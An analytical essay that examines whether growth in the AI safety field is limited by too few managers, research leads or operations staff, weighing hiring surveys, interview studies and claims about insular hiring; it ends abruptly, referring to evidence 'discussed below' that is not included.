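# Is AI safety really short of managers? The case against the management bottleneck

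## The claim that managers limit the growth of AI safety

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. Some people in the field work on safety teams at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known). Others work in university groups, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or at nonprofits such as METR, which measures how much AI systems can do on their own. Still others run training programmes, lobby, recruit or give out grants.

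There is no proper census of the field. The closest thing to one is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which lists 70 technical organisations and 49 that work on policy, governance and advocacy, with a headcount for each. McAleese estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, which count two half-time staff as one) work in technical research and 500 in everything else, for a total of 1,100, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. His fitted curves show growth of 21% a year in technical staff and about 30% a year in non-technical staff.

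The headcounts are rough estimates. McAleese found organisations through web searches and Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, then used their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications to make what he called "an intuitive guess" at their size. He posted the result on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where much of the field's public debate takes place, and most readers who responded told him his numbers were too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, objected that he had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who do the same work under another name. That reader's own centre had about 18 technical staff, but the list gave 10. Another noticed that McAleese had always revised his figures for past years upward, and extrapolated that the present figure was 50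 to 100% too low, which would mean there were 900 to 1,200 technical staff. A few corrections would lower the count. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's listed work concerned the risks McAleese had in mind.

The growth rate is less reliable than the total. The model uses each organisation's 2025 headcount for every year since it opened, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the figures for early years, so real growth was probably faster than 21%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of three years of public posts on hiring, found no reliable newer total.

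The need for managers depends more on how these people are spread across groups than on how many there are. Of the 69 technical groups in McAleese's corrected table, 54 have ten people or fewer, and the other 15 hold more than half the staff. A group of five hardly needs a manager. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report based on 31 interviews, found that organisations started looking for managers and communicators at somewhere between 10 and 30 staff, while smaller ones still wanted people to run experiments. So a shortage of managers would affect the minority of organisations that employ most of the people, and any small group trying to become a large one.

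Meanwhile, the supply of newcomers has grown sharply. Fellowships are programmes of several months in which newcomers do research under a mentor. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, they are expected to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese found in the entire field the year before. Those who get jobs will need supervision. Many people who run, fund or advise AI safety organisations think the field has money, applicants and things to work on, but that its growth is limited by management capacity, which is the number of people it can direct, supervise and develop well with the managers it has.

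### Three shortages under one name

People who make this claim do not all have the same missing person in mind.

Some people who make this claim mean a shortage of research leads, who choose a research direction and supervise those who carry it out. This shortage was the main complaint when MATS Research, which runs one of the largest fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A research lead needs years of research experience, and recruiting harder can't shorten that much.

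Others mean research managers and line managers, who plan projects, coach people and clear obstacles without necessarily deciding what the research should be. MATS employs research managers to guide and coordinate its fellows. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours wrote after talking to MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, calls research management "a substantial bottleneck". It attributes this to the job requiring some familiarity with the research as well as skill with people, and to people who care about AI safety mostly preferring to do research rather than manage it. Yet a great research manager need not be a great researcher, and former project managers and executive coaches can do well. If that is right, the pool of possible research managers is far larger than the pool of possible research leads.

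Still others mean senior operations staff, such as chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and heads of operations. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, these are among the posts that employers find hardest to fill. The argument for their importance is that a good head of operations may free an organisation to hire several more researchers, while a vacancy may stop it hiring any. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs training programmes for newcomers, extends this claim to generalists at every level, including junior ones. It wrote that the field's ability to find and train non-technical people was becoming the binding constraint on growth. Kairos wrote this while announcing $50 million to build such training and hiring for ten posts itself, so it has a stake in the diagnosis, though it may also be well placed to make it.

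The remedy depends on which kind of manager the field lacks. If it lacks research leads, it should train its better junior researchers to become leads as fast as it can, and recruiting management consultants would achieve little. Consultants might be the right people to recruit if it lacks heads of operations.

### What a binding constraint is

Kairos's phrase "binding constraint" comes from economics, where it means the only input that would raise output now if there were more of it.

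Take an invented field. It has ten projects worth doing, research leads for six, staff for twenty and money for fifteen. Every project needs all of these, so the number that actually run is the smallest of the four:

projects running = min(10, 6, 20, 15) = 6

If the field's funding doubled, it would still run six projects and would leave the extra money unspent. If it trained more junior staff, it would still run six and would turn away more applicants. Two more leads would let it run eight projects, and four would let it run ten. A fifth, like the extra money, would add no projects, because the field would have run out of ideas worth pursuing.

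Stated carefully, the management-bottleneck claim is about where the next person or dollar would help most. It does not imply that managers matter more than researchers in general. It can also be true this year and false in two years because people acted on it.

The example assumes that money cannot buy leads. Suppose instead that the field could hire a lead away from an AI company, at a cost of three projects' budgets on top of the project's own. The first six projects use six of the fifteen units of money, leaving nine. Each extra project costs four, so the field can afford two more, for a total of eight. Three further units would pay for a ninth. Money now raises output, and someone looking at the same empty posts could fairly say that the field is short of money. An old blog post, *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, raises this as a challenge to employers in effective altruism,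 a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good and that has supplied much of AI safety's staff and funding. If they were desperate for a kind of researcher, did they raise the salary a lot? If they could not afford to, were they not short of funds?

The example also treats the field as one pool. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two organisations of ten people each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for twelve months without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million and has heard from several suitable people but cannot pay them. A field containing both is short of talent and money at once. A field has a single constraint only to the extent that money and people can move between organisations, and in practice they move slowly.

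### Eight conditions for growth

Real organisations need more than four inputs. The fullest list comes from a forum post that also circulates as a machine-read podcast episode in the Nonlinear Library, a series that turns forum writing into audio. The original appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 June 2024. Its author was Peter Wildeford, who ran a research organisation at the time. Wildeford (2024), in *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing a Research Organization*, held that one of eight things is always what stops an organisation growing, though which one may change. Paraphrased, an organisation needs:

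1. enough important, neglected and workable research to occupy one more person;
2. enough skill at prioritising to pick that research out;
3. enough talented researchers available to hire;
4. enough people management and project management to point new hires at the right work;
5. enough operations capacity to run hiring rounds, bring people in and stay within the law;
6. enough money to pay for all of this;
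7. time, because new people take a while to join and become productive however well everything else goes;
8. a good enough culture that existing staff are comfortable with the growth.

This list is one manager's summary of his own experience and isn't based on data, but it helps distinguish the three versions of the claim. A shortage of research managers falls under condition 4, and a shortage of operations staff under condition 5. A shortage of research leads falls under conditions 2, 3 and 4, because a lead chooses the research, is a talented researcher in high demand, and directs other people. Three organisations that each need a research lead could therefore correctly tell a surveyor that they lack strategy, talent and management respectively.

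In the comments on the original post, a reader asked Wildeford what most organisations would say held them back, and he guessed funding, talent or management. He had written that people basically never name condition 1, and that he had at some point run into every other constraint himself. But he added that leaders often cannot tell when strategy is their problem, because they may not know that their strategy is bad, and that organisations tend to underrate how much operations hold them back. The reader suspected that condition 1 goes unreported for a similar reason, since plausible projects are easy to think up but it is hard to show that any of them would have much effect.

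If Wildeford is right, leaders who are surveyed will report a shortage of managers far more readily than a mistaken research direction. They notice the shortage every week, while the mistaken direction may seem to them like progress.

Conditions 7 and 8 limit growth, and extra managers would only partly lift that limit. Kairos has grown from three staff in January 2026 to twelve, and plans to have eighteen by the end of the year. One reader of its announcement warned that if an organisation grows too fast, its founders may not know how to steer it.

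### Five objections, and what would tell them apart

Critics of the management-bottleneck claim make five main objections. The first is that insular hiring creates the shortage, because organisations consider only people who already know the field's arguments and share its outlook. The second is that managers from other fields could do the job after a short introduction, so the supply is much larger than employers think. The third is that AI companies have taken on thousands of staff in a few years, which suggests that a lack of managers does not stop a determined organisation from growing. The fourth is that the real limit is unclear research direction, and more managers would only organise more work of doubtful value. The fifth is that the real limit is funders, who have too few people to assess projects and so leave money undistributed and capable teams unfunded.

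The objection based on AI companies compares AI safety with another industry, so testing it means looking at how those companies grew. The objection about outside managers depends mainly on how well they perform once hired. The other objections are competing diagnoses of the field today, and each would lead us to expect different things.

| If the real limit is | Unfilled posts | Rejected applicants | Pay | Idle money |
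|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few managers | Senior posts stay open even when employers search widely | Many capable juniors, very few proven managers | Climbs for managers, much less for juniors | Sits with organisations that cannot supervise more staff |
| Insular hiring | Senior posts stay open at employers who insist on insiders, and fill at those who do not | Include proven managers who would have coped | Moves little, since a higher offer does not turn an outsider into an insider | Sits with the choosiest employers |
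| Unclear research direction | Posts fill, but the extra staff produce little of value | Many, at every level | Climbs only for the few who can set a direction | Sits with funders who see nothing worth backing |
| Too few grantmakers | Few posts, because teams with leads and plans await a grant | Include managers whom employers wanted and could not pay | Flat at organisations, rising for grantmakers | Sits with donors |
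| Too little money | Few posts | Include managers whom employers wanted and could not pay | Flat | None |

Much of the evidence people cite in this argument fits several of the five diagnoses. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, complained that each new role on the 80,000 Hours job board seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. We would expect that under any of the five, so it doesn't help us choose between them unless we know how many of those applicants had managed people before.

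*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) lists the 69 posts that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. About 46% had explicitly senior titles, and 6% were open to people early in their careers. These figures fit a shortage of managers, but they fit insular hiring equally well, since a post also stays on the website when the employer is too choosy to fill it. A count from a single day does not show how long any post had been open.

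Kairos offers a base salary of $140,000 to $195,000 for senior posts and $105,000 to $145,000 for generalists, with more in expensive cities. The senior posts pay about a third more, so Kairos does not look desperate to fill them. But the table is about changes in pay, and one employer's advertisement shows only what it pays now.

Idle money is the most promising of the four signs, because where it sits is as informative as whether it exists. Money stuck in the accounts of organisations that cannot hire suggests a shortage of managers or insular hiring. Money that never leaves the donors suggests a shortage of grantmakers or of convincing projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* places most of the idle money with donors. Telling those last two causes apart would require looking at the proposals that funders turned down or never got round to reading.

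## The case for a management limit and the evidence behind it

The argument for a management limit starts from the limited attention of experienced people. John Teichman set it out most fully in the study he wrote for MATS after its 23 interviews of late 2025. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, and extra funding does not raise that number. An organisation with few senior researchers can't spare the time to train anyone, so it hires people who need almost no supervision. Most of them are already senior researchers, and good newcomers are left out.

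Teichman only hints at why the shortage would last when he hopes that today's newcomers will "eventually mentor others". Someone who never gets a first job in the field doesn't learn to run a project alone, so they can't supervise the next newcomer. This year's shortage of supervisors then causes another one in five years.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a field starts with 100 supervisors, nobody leaves, and one junior in ten becomes a supervisor each year. If every supervisor takes on five juniors, the field has about 500 supervisors after four years. If they are more cautious and take on one each, it has 146. But if supervisors with five juniors teach so badly that only one in fifty becomes a supervisor each year, the larger teams produce no more supervisors than the smaller ones, and the cautious supervisors were right to take on fewer. The argument depends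 on how quickly teaching gets worse as teams grow, and nobody seems to have measured that in AI safety.

The closest thing to an estimate is in the comments under MATS's 2024 report, where one of its authors wrote that a manager makes room for five to ten more hires. The same author said many interviewees had asked for something like fifty people to run experiments, ten to manage them and one or two with original ideas. The review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites MATS as reporting that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in the field. If the same were true of the 2,000 to 2,500 people due to finish fellowships in 2026, they would need 160 to 400 new managers, at five to ten hires per manager. This is surely too high, because MATS probably places its fellows better than most programmes do, but even half that number would be a lot for a field of perhaps 1,100 people.

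The same author also estimated that a manager is responsible for about half the output of a team of five to ten, so hiring one is like hiring 2.5 to 5 ordinary staff. That holds only if the organisation could not have hired the team without the manager, and can find the team once the manager arrives. Those two conditions are more or less the management-bottleneck claim, so the calculation shows how much a manager would matter if the claim were true, but isn't evidence for it.

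### The older claim about research leads

People worried about a shortage of research leads before they worried about managers in general. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argued that alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) should follow many more separate lines at once, because time might be short and different approaches would fail in different ways. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of good research leads. Engineers and other contributors were easier to train or hire, and there were more of them to choose from because they did not need to share the field's values as closely as a lead did.

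Kidd wrote the memo on 7 May 2023 as a list of discussion points and gave his evidence briefly. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, had shrunk, partly because it could not train or hire more research managers. People had founded few new organisations despite enormous interest in the field. Anthropic was hiring a lot, but its safety teams were still small. When a researcher named Vivek joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it immediately hired five people despite a long hiring freeze.

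The MIRI case is the most useful of these because hiring resumed as soon as one person arrived, as we would expect if leads were the binding constraint. But it is a single case, and MIRI may have had other reasons to start hiring again. Redwood is weaker evidence because Kidd wrote only that it shrank "partially" for lack of managers and did not discuss the other causes. Anthropic's small safety teams might reflect how the company chose to divide its staff.

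The memo ends by recommending mentorship, which Kidd's own programme, MATS, provides, as the best way to produce research leads. A year later, MATS partly withdrew the claim that research leadership was the main limit on AI safety. In a 2024 report that Kidd co-wrote, it investigated this "oft-repeated claim" and judged it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations whose leaders were overstretched, and even there skill with people often mattered more than insight into research strategy. Small organisations usually formed around a founder's ideas and had plenty to work on.

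One reader, who worked on the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside AI models (interpretability), thought the 2024 report still understated the importance of managers. The reader quoted the team's April 2024 update, in which the team called managers its most important hire and wrote, "Our growth is likely to be bottlenecked on management capacity". This is some of the most direct evidence for the claim, because the team was describing its own growth and belonged to a well-funded company. The team was also looking for an unusual combination of a research or engineering background, experience managing people and projects, and enthusiasm for its agenda.

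A co-author of the MATS report predicted in reply that if management became a massive bottleneck at Anthropic, the company would make its management jobs less demanding, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads. If so, an employer that keeps every requirement while a post stays empty for a year can probably operate without filling it.

### What employers told MATS in 2025

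The late 2025 study covers more kinds of organisation than the 2024 report, from funders and think tanks to AI companies and government bodies. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman did all the interviews, mostly with founders, hiring managers and the leads of teams or programmes. He described the result as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study, so we can't tell how many of the 23 complained of too few supervisors, or whether anyone disagreed.

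His main finding about hiring is that employers rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a colleague whose standards they understand, and much less on credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references helped little because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships have become an important route to a job partly because a mentor can watch a fellow for months. Even so, employers thought a three-month project was often too short to show whether someone could do well without close supervision.

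Employers might well behave like this because they have no time to correct a bad hire, but they might also do so because they prefer people in their own circle. The finding therefore does little to distinguish a shortage of managers from insular hiring.

The technical organisations' strongest demand, however, was for people who can quickly run experiments within a research agenda that someone else has set. If supervisors were the scarcest input, we might expect employers to ask for them first. This demand is compatible with a management limit if employers want experimenters so experienced that nobody has to supervise them, but the shortage would then be of self-sufficient researchers. More managers would help only if employers then became willing to hire people who need managing.

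BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses on AI safety, reported something similar in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The organisations' main difficulty was finding people who cared about AI risk and could "own and lead work independently". The examples included engineers who managed no one as well as team leads. BlueDot also noted that these organisations had under 50 people and could not match the salaries at big technology companies, so pay may explain some of their difficulty.

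MATS drew six recommendations from its interviews, none of which would directly produce more supervisors. Employers wanted either longer trials of candidates or four-week trials that would let them screen four or five times as many people. They also wanted standard evaluations from mentors, more practice on large codebases, placements in government and a broader grasp of strategy. Several of these would mainly help an overstretched employer pick the right junior, which is sensible but doesn't address the number of supervisors.

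Teichman reported one clear exception to the pattern. Some larger, well-established organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them. He did not name them or say how many there were. If they include the largest employers, the exception is important, because 15 groups employ more than half of the technical staff in McAleese's count. An extra manager would not let the organisations with these rules hire more people until someone higher up approved the posts.

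Fellowships provide some evidence against the supervision argument at an earlier stage too. They exist to provide supervision, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Yet many also take fewer people than they have room for, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, whose author was preparing separate research on the subject. If selectors turn away thousands of people while places stay empty, they must either think the applicants are not good enough or be bad at judging them. A defender of the supervision argument could answer that a fellowship with a spare desk and stipend may still lack a mentor with spare time.

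The case for a management limit is weakest in policy work. MATS held fewer interviews about governance, and the main gap it found there was direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how policy gets made. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no public information on what policy organisations need. These organisations, which make up something like half the field, may be short of managers too, but there is little published evidence either way.

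### How AI tools change the argument

Employers also told MATS that AI was making juniors less useful. Senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed and corrected it. Juniors often accepted the output and built tangled code that someone else had to rewrite. Over the following two to five years, the organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with good judgment about research and strategy who could direct AI systems.

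If they are right, the shortage of supervisors will be harder to fix, because fewer junior posts means fewer people learning the job while the need for experienced people rises. But the field would also need a different kind of senior person. A researcher who directs ten coding agents may get a great deal done without supervising any employees. A field full of such researchers would need more research leads and perhaps fewer line managers, and the number of staff it could manage would be a poor measure of what it could produce.

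These are employers' impressions from late 2025, not measurements of how juniors and seniors perform with the tools, and coding tools change a lot in a year. The forecasts are even less certain. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, although few organisations in the 2024 interviews had shown much interest in hiring them.

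### The 80,000 Hours surveys

The boldest published claim of a shortage of senior operations staff and managers comes from 80,000 Hours, which wrote in its 2026 review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, that growth was "already bottlenecked by a lack of senior management and operational leadership talent". It expected the problem to get worse because philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over the coming years. One nonprofit it knew of planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. An expert told it that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates wanted the job.

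The statement is based on two surveys of AI safety organisations, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. According to the review, organisations in both surveys struggled most to hire chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior programme or people managers.

The first of these is presumably the survey that 80,000 Hours ran in 2025, and its published results only partly support this. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reported on 38 respondents, described as hiring managers in the title and as people running top organisations in the text. The hardest people to find were great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field. Chiefs of staff do come first, but the article has nothing on chief operating officers, directors of operations or managers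 of people and programmes, and it doesn't report how many respondents named each profile. The version on the 80,000 Hours website, *Survey results*, has no more detail.

Barnes also told job hunters that they did not need ten years of experience, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of experienced managers. Several respondents had written that, outside technical research, a talented person or someone with one to three years in a relevant skill might need only a course or fellowship to be hired. However, the newsletter was meant to encourage readers, and the full replies may well contain more about senior posts than Barnes had room to report.

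The grantmaker's survey is harder to assess. 80,000 Hours doesn't name the grantmaker or give the survey's figures, and there seems to be no published version. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* bases its claim that senior operations staff are scarce on unpublished data, possibly from the same survey, and on five unpublished interviews with people who do that work. Outsiders therefore can't check the best evidence for the shortage of heads of operations.

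### Hard to fill does not mean limiting

The surveys have a bigger problem than missing tables. According to Barnes, 80,000 Hours asked what sort of people organisations were hiring, how candidates could prepare, and which qualities were hardest to find. As far as the published account shows, it did not ask what was stopping organisations from growing. Yet the 80,000 Hours review treats difficulty in hiring as a limit on growth. Near the beginning, it describes senior management and operations roles as the ones organisations most struggled to fill. Later, it says the same two surveys identified these roles as "the most important bottleneck to growth".

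A post may be hard to fill because few people have the skill, even if the organisation manages well without it. Mandarin speakers, for example, are on the same list of hard-to-find people as chiefs of staff, but nobody concludes that AI safety would grow faster with more Mandarin speakers. To show that a vacancy limits growth, we would need to know whether filling it would lead the organisation to hire, say, six more researchers or just leave its chief executive with less email.

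80,000 Hours itself reports that many organisations have trained and promoted early-career staff instead of hiring senior people from outside. One expert would have accepted several fewer years of management experience in someone who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. The MATS report author who estimated the value of managers also said that many organisations find their managers among people who have been there for more than a year. This considerably weakens the supervision argument. Newcomers can become supervisors fairly quickly once hired, so the shortage would sustain itself mainly by keeping people from being hired.

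Defenders of the management limit reasonably reply that promoting researchers can hide a shortage of managers instead of curing it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that if an organisation can't replace its leader, a researcher may take over out of duty. The post is then filled, but a good researcher has stopped doing research and the organisation may have a poor manager. A survey of vacancies would miss this, so surveys could understate the problem.

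Some organisations in the field have grown quickly. Kairos doubled in size in six months, despite the shortage it describes. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, in one year the funder Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten, and the technical safety team at Coefficient Giving tripled. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in the field. None of these groups seems unable to grow, but they are small, and doubling from six people to twelve takes far fewer managers than doubling from forty to eighty.

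In *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, a 2025 recruitment page, the funder Coefficient Giving called leadership capacity "an increasingly important constraint" on a division that expected to give away more than $500 million that year. It reported that hiring senior generalists in roles such as chief of staff had helped. This is better evidence than a list of difficult vacancies because it includes the result of trying to ease the limit. However, the page was written to persuade senior generalists to apply, and the division works on pandemics as well as AI.

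Job advertisements provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of what limits growth. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of posts from the 80,000 Hours job board. Advertisements for leadership positions most often combined management with operations, strategy or policy, and research and technical skills were not very important in them. If the field's main shortage were of research leads, we might have expected the opposite, although organisations may well find research leads through their networks without advertising. Advertisements also show only what employers asked for, not how many good candidates applied.

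A commenter on *AI safety is maturing* suggested adding up what the field spends on each kind of role, which might reveal more than a survey in which organisations report "what pains me today". If managers were really in short supply, we would expect their share of spending to be rising, but nobody appears to have done the calculation.

### Who collected the evidence

The samples are small and hand-picked, but the field is small too. McAleese listed 119 organisations, so 38 leaders could represent nearly a third of them. However, 80,000 Hours and MATS chose whom to approach, and neither published how many people declined or how it decided which organisations counted. All of these studies also miss people who might found new organisations and supervise staff there, because those roles don't appear as vacancies. A reader of the 2024 MATS report noticed this and wrote that asking existing organisations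 how many people with original ideas they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. One of the report's authors replied that they had deliberately avoided commenting on what new organisations need.

The sources are also less independent than their number suggests. Kidd wrote the 2023 memo, managed and edited the 2024 report, and gave guidance and editorial support to the 2025 study. He was the main source for the 80,000 Hours article that called research management a substantial bottleneck. He also commented on a draft of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which warns that most of it relies heavily on him and MATS, and that the part on grantmaking relies on Coefficient Giving's staff. On the podcast Into AI Safety, about 18 months after the 2024 report, Kidd called managers and others who make researchers more productive the low-hanging fruit of building the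 field. He said the 31 interviews behind this view covered leaders or hiring managers at "all the major AI safety labs". The report's list of interviewees also includes social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts.

Kidd may be right, and he probably knows more about hiring in this field than almost anyone. But he contributed to all four or five of the documents that agree, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

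Most of these authors also stand to gain from a shortage of people who know AI safety, since it raises demand for their training or advice. MATS trains researchers and asked for donations at the end of its study. 80,000 Hours invited suitable readers of its review to book a call with its advisers, and BlueDot ended its article by recommending its own free course.

However, these groups' interests don't all favour reporting a management shortage. MATS mostly produces junior researchers, yet it reported that employers have trouble absorbing them. An organisation that only wanted to justify its programme would have chosen a different finding. 80,000 Hours, whose job board advertises thousands of roles a year, would also find it easier to tell readers that every kind of newcomer is in demand. Self-interest better explains the remedies these groups propose, which tend to involve more of what they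 already do, than the shortage they describe.

The best check would be whether earlier reports' predictions were correct. A reader asked MATS this about its 2024 report, worried that people might train for roles that never appeared. Teichman replied that MATS had not expressly assessed it, but that if the past was any guide, such predictions were "directionally correct". Even directional correctness would be hard to establish, because the 2024 interviewees disagreed about what the field would need. He suggested looking again in two years.

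## Whether selective hiring creates the shortage

Most of the evidence for a shortage of managers comes from employers who say they can't find the people they need. Critics reply that such people do apply and that employers turn them away. In their view, organisations fill good posts through personal recommendations, put strangers through months of tests, mark them down for not knowing the community's vocabulary, and then blame unfilled posts on a lack of managers.

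Few people dispute that hiring in AI safety is slow, selective and dependent on personal connections, but MATS and the critics disagree about why. MATS thinks employers are selective because supervision is scarce and nobody has time to help a new employee who struggles. The critics think selectiveness is a habit from when the field was a small circle of young researchers, and that it keeps out people who could supervise. Lowering standards would bring in managers with little downside if the critics are right, but would fill organisations with staff nobody has time to supervise if MATS is right.

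The two causes could also reinforce each other. An organisation that turns away outside managers has fewer supervisors, which may make it choosier about juniors.

### What employers said about referrals

In 2026 two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety published two linked interview studies, one mainly about employers and one mainly about applicants. For the employer study they wrote to about 20 organisations and heard back from 12. By the time they published, they had held seven interviews, including two with the same person, and received one written answer. Most respondents worked in governance or in training newcomers, and the pair acknowledged that they had heard too little from technical organisations.

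Four respondents said they usually hire operations staff and managers through personal connections, and all but one of the rest implied it. They might hire someone they already knew, someone a departing colleague suggested, or someone they had met at a conference. Several had advertised openly but got few applications, or applicants who knew too little about the field.

The reasons employers gave for this concern the difficulty of judging candidates and have little to do with disliking outsiders. AI tools have made applications so easy to write that a good one is no longer strong evidence of interest or clear thinking. Completing a fellowship in effective altruism used to be a good sign of a candidate's values, but it counts for less as AI safety grows apart from that movement. Hiring managers who have spent their careers in the field find it hard to judge experience in consulting, government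 or industry.

AI safety organisations disagree about what to look for in candidates. Some put commitment to the mission first and assume that a committed person can learn the rest. Others look for professional skill, because they think anyone willing to accept the field's salaries has already shown commitment. A former civil servant with a strong record might therefore be hired by one organisation and rejected by another.

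Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, described this from an outsider's perspective. She is a freelance web designer who spent about six months volunteering for two AI safety organisations, taking courses and attending events, and had promising leads but no paid contract. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, replied with his thoughts on how to ask for highly skilled ones. He said that the word "senior" suggests years served more than ability, that inviting anyone who can do the job tends to test self-confidence, and that inviting only those who have done it before excludes many who could. He said that asking people he trusts for names works better because they understand what he means, but conceded that it keeps him hiring within his own circle.

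The problem West describes is a lack of information, and it would exist even if the field had plenty of supervisors and no prejudice. It still has the effect critics complain about, because an experienced manager outside the circle never hears of the post. Another reader of Marais's account compared the result to musical chairs, with the same people moving between the same organisations.

One leader in the employer study, from a small, established research organisation, said hiring for operations was not among its main problems. It had recently filled its difficult vacancy through a referral. That is evidence against a universal shortage, but a referral often moves a capable person from one AI safety organisation to another, leaving the first with a vacancy to fill.

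Eight interviews and replies can't show how common any of this is. The pair also disclosed that they had started out with a remedy in mind, a fellowship for generalists. To their credit, they reported the leader who saw no shortage.

### What applicants went through

For the applicant study, the pair did 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. The professionals had 15 years' experience on average, in areas such as law, technology, government, healthcare and operations.

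One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Reviewers reportedly spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each applicant. At five minutes each, 670 applications would take about 56 hours to review. At 30 seconds each, they would take under six hours, but a reviewer reading that fast would probably overlook a good manager whose previous employers they didn't recognise.

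Those who got past this stage could wait a long time. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. They would have expected less for a more senior post in another industry. Another candidate completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who did not know their earlier work.

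Seven professionals remarked on how cautious employers were, and some had heard employers say they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. The professionals found this odd in a field that is comfortable making risky grants. Many people in AI safety also expect very powerful AI within years, so a post left empty for eight months may be empty for much of the time that matters.

The most persuasive evidence of insularity came from people on the hiring side, who had less reason to complain. Five of them described questions about values that in practice measured familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they used the right words. Three organisations admitted that they found it hard to judge credentials from elsewhere. In response to the study, a public-health professional with more than 20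 years' experience, much of it in government, said that several people in AI safety had told them former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field, although public-health staff routinely make decisions with too little information.

The professionals' testimony needs more caution. Most of them came to the study through the publicity around the employer study, which had already argued that outsiders face an unreliable route into the field. People who had found a job quickly had less reason to get in touch. The study did not separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. Employers also rarely tell applicants why they rejected them, as several interviewees complained. The interviewees' accounts are good evidence that the hiring process is long and obscure, but they can't establish that the people it rejected would have been good managers.

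### Whether the rejected applicants were good enough

One hiring manager in the applicant study regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked immediately qualified to go forward. This may be the critics' best number, but it describes how applicants looked at the first sift, and some of the same interviews suggest that those impressions can mislead. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. A recruiter met applicants who could not talk about the experience listed on their CVs, and other interviewees had seen CVs that matched the job description so closely that they could hardly be genuine.

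However, the organisation that was disappointed by candidates with impressive CVs also had a candidate with a less obviously suitable background who did very well in the trial. If CVs can make people look either better or worse than they are, employers are right to insist on trials, but they are probably also rejecting good people before the trial stage.

A person who matches experienced operations staff with AI safety employers collected some of the few figures on how often these searches fail. In July 2026 they reviewed 27 searches for senior operations staff from the previous six months. Seven had ended in a hire, and a few more did the following month. Many had lasted at least four months and drawn hundreds of applicants. In the worst cases, a team of fewer than ten people devoted the equivalent of one full-time employee to the search for months. About half of the successful searches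 had not been open to the public.

The matchmaker first assumed that experienced people who understood and cared about AI safety were extremely rare. After speaking to about 100 people, roughly 40 of whom had more than ten years' experience, the matchmaker decided there were many. Some of these people never heard back from one employer, then reached the final stage with another and were told they did not fit the culture. But the matchmaker had not employed any of them. Few of the matchmaker's roughly 60 referrals had led to offers, although the oldest was only two weeks old.

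A community organiser in Sydney thought the matchmaker was too quick to blame employers. If someone fails both a quick first look and a longer, more open-minded assessment, the most likely explanation may be that they are unsuitable. Some employers were wary of outsiders because they had regretted hiring them before. An outsider who suits only one job is hard to promote, and other organisations may treat the appointment as an endorsement. Yet the organiser agreed that so many failed searches suggested a desperate need for more people.

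A candidate with mixed results may be slightly below the standard everywhere, or may be good but judged inconsistently. There is some reason to suspect inconsistent judging. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance, and reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each. The 2023 evidence discussed below includes a case of this kind.

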